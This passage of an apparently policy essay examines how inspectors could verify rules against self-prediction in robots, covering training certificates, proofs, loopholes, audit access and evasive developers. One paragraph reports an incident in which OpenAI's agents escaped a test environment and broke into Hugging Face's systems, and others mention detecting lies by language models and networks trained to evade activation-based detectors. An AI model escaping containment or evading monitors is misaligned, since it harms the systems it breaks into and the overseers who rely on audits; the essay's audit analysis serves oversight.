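If the average loss on held-out examples is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, the score is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the average score for each segment of data was highest at the first checkpoint after that segment. Choi and colleagues also faked checkpoints by blending two real ones, and the fakes lacked this peak. They also require the developer to derive the initial weights and the order of the data from the data itself, so that changing one example changes both. This makes it very hard to work backwards from a network to an innocent dataset that would have produced it.

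If the inspector samples 1 per cent of the examples, the new checks take about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. But the method can miss modest amounts of undeclared data in a few segments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't know the training data in advance. It therefore couldn't verify the warehouse robot's practice in the simulator.

A withholding rule would also be hard to verify because proving what data a developer used doesn't prove what loss the developer used. A recorded demonstration contains an image, a command and the next image. Imitation uses only the image and the command, but a prediction loss can use all three. A developer could therefore declare its recordings accurately and still conceal a prediction loss. Choi and colleagues' definition requires a valid method to catch false declarations about the data, but not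 about the loss. Retraining a segment of the training run should expose the hidden loss, since it would have changed the weights, but only if the inspector chooses a segment where the developer used it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check the training updates directly. Software running alongside the training records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data does). It replays a random sample of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure, which includes the loss. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by up to 19%.

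Replaying only a sample of updates can miss small amounts of cheating. If the software replays each update with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that it misses all of k false updates is 0.99ᵏ, which is 90 per cent for 10 false updates but only 5 per cent for 300. A prediction loss probably needs far more than 300 updates to teach a network much, so this method suits a ban on prediction losses fairly well. The method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording software. The inspector also has to read the declared procedure, because the certificate shows only that the developer followed it.

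A developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about a network without revealing its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out every training step as declared from proofs that the training or the finished network has a particular property. Verifying a ban on prediction losses seems to require a proof of every step, which is extremely slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove.

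Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a finished language model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test examples, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. However, the proof doesn't cover how the developer arrived at the weights, so an auditor can't use it to enforce a rule about training.

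### Loopholes in a rule about training

The warehouse robot's developers could drop the next-view loss, retrain the policy and still end up with self-prediction, without intending to evade the rule. The Sokoban agent developed part of a forward model from reward alone, so its training record would show no violation.

If the rule covered only the last stage of training, developers could use a prediction loss earlier and drop it before release. Removing the predictor from the finished robot doesn't undo what the loss taught the policy, and the removal may not be permanent. Zhang and colleagues note that FutureNav's users can switch its forward model back on when they want the system to look ahead. An inspector would need to ask whether the warehouse company had kept a copy of its view predictor that still works with the policy.

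Distillation, in which developers train one policy to imitate another, creates a less obvious loophole. A teacher with a forward model can compare the predicted results of several commands and choose the best. The student is trained only to match the teacher's choices, so its loss has no prediction term. The student may still learn some look-ahead, as Leela's chess network did by imitating the results of a search.

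Training in a learned simulator creates a similar loophole, because the simulator is a separate network with its own training history. According to Lu and colleagues, current uses of world-action models include generating synthetic training data and improving policies in imagined environments. A hash of the training data identifies the examples but doesn't show whether a forward model generated them. To close these loopholes, a rule would have to cover every model that contributed data, rewards or commands. It couldn't exclude every teacher with a forward model, because human demonstrators have forward models too.

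Inherited backbones are the hardest to deal with. Liu and Sharma's certificate starts from a set of initial weights, and if those came from another company, the certificate shows nothing about how that company trained them. The easiest cryptographic proofs have the same gap. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with proofs of fine-tuning that changes only a small added component, because the large base model stays fixed. A regulator could exempt backbones, but that would allow a policy built on a video generator that had already learned to predict. Requiring certificates for backbones would exclude most current VLAs, at least until backbone makers began certifying their training.

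After retraining, the warehouse company could show that its own training stages contained no prediction loss, but it would not know whether the backbone's training had included one.

### Access to outputs, weights and a simulator

A rule against encoding or using self-prediction applies to the network as it is now, so the inspector can test it without a complete history. The choice of tests depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, auditors can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and permission to retrain the network. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which auditors can run any test on the system but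 can't copy its weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because outputs show how a system behaves and the method works for any architecture. Richens and colleagues' betting procedure, for example, recovers a forward model from a policy's choices alone. If the rule counted any information recoverable this way as "encoded", a sufficiently general robot would fail just for being good at its work. A narrower rule would ban only networks that compute predictions, but auditors can't use outputs alone to distinguish such a network from one that has stored a good response for each situation.

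With access to the weights, the inspector can use probes, change activations and compare the model with randomly weighted copies. To enforce a rule about use, the inspector also needs the rest of the robot's software. The warehouse robot, for example, might have a Kalman filter that uses its motor commands to predict how far the wheels have carried it. A literal ban on using self-prediction would cover this filter and much other ordinary control engineering, so the rule would have to explicitly exempt or ban such uses.

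Casper and colleagues' categories don't include a simulator, because they were writing about AI systems in general. For a robot, a simulator is nearly as important as the weights, because it lets an inspector reset a situation exactly and try commands that would damage a real robot. The warehouse company's learned simulator would be a poor choice, since it may be inaccurate for commands that were rare in its training data. A conventional physics simulator would be better, if the inspector first compared it with recordings from the real robot.

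How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained networks to carry out three kinds of audit with varying amounts of access, queries and computing capacity. More data and computing capacity helped more than deeper access when the networks measured a classifier's fairness. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a model's response to a different input, and access to early layers helped most.

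The third audit, which tried to detect lies told by four large language models, is the closest to a search for self-prediction. Access to one hidden layer was important, and further layers added little. Deeper access didn't always help the auditing network detect kinds of lies it hadn't trained on. A detector calibrated on planted forward models might likewise work less well on ones that emerged on their own. Goyal and colleagues' method also requires labelled examples, and few robot policies are known to have or to lack self-prediction.

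An inspector would need far more access than outside investigators have recently been given. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

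Two proposals would give auditors more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access and suggests that the highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit models whose capabilities have jumped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that greater assurance will probably require access to weights or activations, or permission to modify the model. It also describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets. So far, the hardware has been tried only with small systems that aren't in commercial use.

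With full access to the warehouse robot, an inspector could test whether its activations predict the effects of different commands. A positive result that held up under the controls would show a breach of the rule against encoding. A negative result would be less informative than usual, because the company had trained the policy to predict its next view, which made self-prediction likely from the start. To test whether the robot uses a prediction, the inspector could erase a predicted collision with a shelf and see whether the robot hit shelves more often. If it didn't, the robot would pass, but only for that prediction and in the situations tested.

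### Repeating the audit

These results apply only to the weights that the inspector tested. The warehouse robot gets new weights every week, and any update could create a forward model or lead the policy to start using one it already had. If each update had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵²).

An inspector can easily check whether the weights have changed by comparing a hash of the robot's current weights with a hash of the tested ones. If they match, the earlier result still applies to the network. If they don't, the inspector has to repeat at least the most sensitive tests, because the hash doesn't show whether the change matters.

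A policy with memory can also adapt without its weights changing, as LocoFormer did within seconds of starting to walk in a new body. The inspector therefore has to let the policy run for a while before testing it. A new camera, a heavier gripper or a separate planning program would also be a reason for another audit, even if the policy's weights stayed the same.

Freezing the weights at release makes auditing more manageable. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) relies on this "frozen deployment" in a proposed controller that has emotion-like states but avoids features that major theories associate with consciousness. The controller can still store records of past situations, but its parameters don't change. With frozen weights, the warehouse robot couldn't learn to handle a new kind of packaging until the next audited release. If releases were quarterly, the company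 would need four audits a year instead of 52.

### Limits on design and tasks

A limit on design is the easiest rule to check. To enforce a ban on memory, the inspector reads the software for anything the policy carries from one step to the next. The inspector can also show the policy the same observation after two different histories, using the same random noise each time. The policy has memory if the commands differ, but a few matching trials don't rule out memory that affects only rare situations, so reading the software is the better check. A proof like Liang and colleagues' would also help, because it shows that the network has the architecture the developer declared.

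The warehouse robot fails because it keeps five seconds of images. Without them, when it turned from a crate to a shelf, it wouldn't know how full the crate was or which part of the shelf it had already searched. It might also keep pulling at a jammed parcel, because it couldn't compare images over time to see that the parcel hadn't moved. Engineers could replace some of this memory with sensors, such as a scale under the crate. But letting the robot read a list of searched shelves from the warehouse computer would only move the memory elsewhere.

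A limit to one-step goals would reduce the robot's usefulness more. Suppose the robot has to take a parcel from the bottom of a stack. Each small pull moves the parcel closer, as requested, until the stack falls over. The company couldn't ask the robot to avoid this, because the fall is several steps away. It could have a separate planner break the job into safe one-step goals, but the planner would probably need a forward model. Theorem 2 shows that a policy for one-step goals doesn't need a forward model, but a particular policy might still have one.

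A ban on memory lets an inspector rule out one ability with a certainty that no probe can provide, because a robot without memory can't compare its predictions with what happens next.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, would change designs much more radically. Hoel wants networks that as few theories of consciousness as possible could count as conscious, including theories not yet proposed. The template is a lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input and has almost no internal processing for a theory to apply to. A complete table for a robot would be impossibly large, since even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Hoel therefore suggests making existing networks more like lookup tables, for instance by distilling them into networks with fewer layers.

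This approach can conflict with a rule about training. A shallow network distilled from a policy with a forward model would be an improvement by Hoel's standards, but a strict ban on prediction losses would exclude it because of its teacher. Hoel also warns that removing a mechanism from a trained network needs strong checks, because transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) can compensate when a part is lost. A developer who removed a forward model from a policy would have to show that other parts hadn't taken over its function.

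### Developers with something to hide

The honest warehouse company's main problem is that it doesn't know what its backbone learned or what its policy computes. It can give the inspector everything it has and accept "unknown" as an answer. An evasive company knows things the inspector doesn't and can choose what the inspector sees. It also has a commercial reason to cheat, because predictive training raised the success rates of robots such as Fast-WAM, and customers couldn't tell from a robot's behaviour how its developers had trained it.

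The simplest way for a company to cheat would be to give the inspector one network and install another on its robots. To prevent this, the inspector could compare the hash of the inspected network with the hashes of those on robots chosen at random from working warehouses. If one robot in 20 ran a different network, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The inspector would have to read the weights directly, since a dishonest company could program its robots to report the right hash.

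The company could also train a clean policy and secretly modify it afterwards. Liu and Sharma's system should catch this, because it checks whether the final weights match those in the certificate. The forward model might instead run on a server that sends advice to the robot. An inspector could cut the network connection without warning and see whether the robot gets worse at avoiding collisions, though losing access to its maps or instructions might have the same effect. Finally, a developer could train a network so that activation-based detectors miss what it computes.

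Evasion therefore weakens all four wordings, but not equally. A developer who hides memory has to hide software or hardware that an inspector could find by taking a robot apart. Hiding a prediction loss means falsifying records or tampering with the software that makes them. Hiding a forward model inside a network leaves the least evidence, and even an honest developer may have one without knowing it.

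### Existing laws and bills

No legislature appears to have adopted a withholding rule for robots. The closest text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Rep. Sherman of California offered to a US House bill in 2026. It would extend a definition in the bill to AI that may have signs of self-awareness, including "the capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time". A robot arm that kept an estimate of its own weight might meet that description. Since the amendment covers AI that "may" have this capacity, a regulator might not have to prove that a particular system has it. Another proposal, described by the Office of Rep. Sherman in *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would set up a federal programme to develop ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness in AI systems.

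Several US states have taken the opposite approach and tried to settle the question by declaration. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) quotes an Ohio bill that says no AI system shall be considered conscious or self-aware. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare all AI systems non-sentient under state law, according to the Missouri House's summary. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and argues for keeping options open. A state that declared all robots non-sentient would have little reason to inspect one for a forward model.

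Other proposals focus on what a system can do. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders, describes a ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Inspectors could test at least the first criterion by comparing a system's outputs with human performance. A withholding rule is harder to enforce because it applies to a computation that may have no visible effect on the robot's behavior.

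### Whether partial verification is worth having

A critic could argue that a rule nobody can verify is useless or even harmful. Honest developers would give up useful training methods, and evasive ones would gain an advantage. A certificate might also reassure people that a robot can't suffer when it shows only that some tests found nothing. This argument is strong against a rule about what a network encodes but weaker against rules about training and memory, which inspectors can check reasonably well. The critic can reply that inspectors would then be checking the wrong thing. The disagreement then depends on whether leaving out a prediction loss or a memory makes self-prediction less likely.

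The evidence on training losses is mixed. The *W2A* experiments suggest that leaving out such a loss reduces forecasting, but the *AdaPolicy* experiments suggest that a loss on later commands can make up for the omission. Neither set of experiments tested action-conditional prediction.

A withholding rule can reduce the risk of self-prediction across an industry without providing much assurance about any particular robot, so its supporters don't need certainty about each one. Suppose that 60 of every 100 robot designs would contain self-prediction without a rule, and that banning prediction losses would reduce this to 40. The ban would prevent 20 cases even if no inspector could tell which designs still contained it. If the rule is meant to reduce risk in this way, regulators should describe a pass as compliance with a training or design requirement, and shouldn't call the robot free of self-prediction.

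Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on what people give up for it. Hoel expects many developers who would never admit that their models might be conscious to use "just-in-case" designs once these are available. That seems plausible for a robot that performs as well without memory, but much less so for one that would drop more parcels or run into people. Self-prediction can also prevent accidents, and it is far more certain that accidents cause harm than that a robot feels something.

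Disclosure would allow "unknown" as an answer, whereas a ban would have to treat it as either compliance or a violation. A developer would report the losses used at each training stage, the source of the backbone, any memory or learning after release, and audit results with their miss rates. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors had, and the same applies here. However, disclosure doesn't stop anyone from building a robot with self-prediction, and an evasive developer can lie in a disclosure as easily as in an application for a certificate.

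Precautions could also increase by degrees. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency an AI system may have, similar to emission standards. Applying this to self-prediction would require a reliable scale, which doesn't exist yet. Borotschnig offers a rough one for self-models, with four levels. A system at the lowest level represents only its task. A system at the second uses private, short-lived signals about its own body to steady its movements. A system at the third links experiences over time to a persistent identity, and one at the fourth has a narrative about its own states and history. Borotschnig recommends staying on the lowest two levels and suggests testing learned networks for features that their designers didn't intend.

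On Borotschnig's scale, a robot arm that briefly predicts its own movement would probably be acceptable, although a strict withholding rule would ban it. Someone who accepts Vallortigara's theory would object, because on that theory a simple comparison of a command with a sensation may be enough for feeling. The scale draws on theories that emphasise widely shared information and representations of one's own mental states, so choosing it means giving those theories more weight.

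The warehouse robot's disclosure would list a next-view training loss, a backbone of unknown history, five seconds of memory and weekly updates. As a modest precaution, a regulator could allow the company to operate the robot but not to change its weights between audits.
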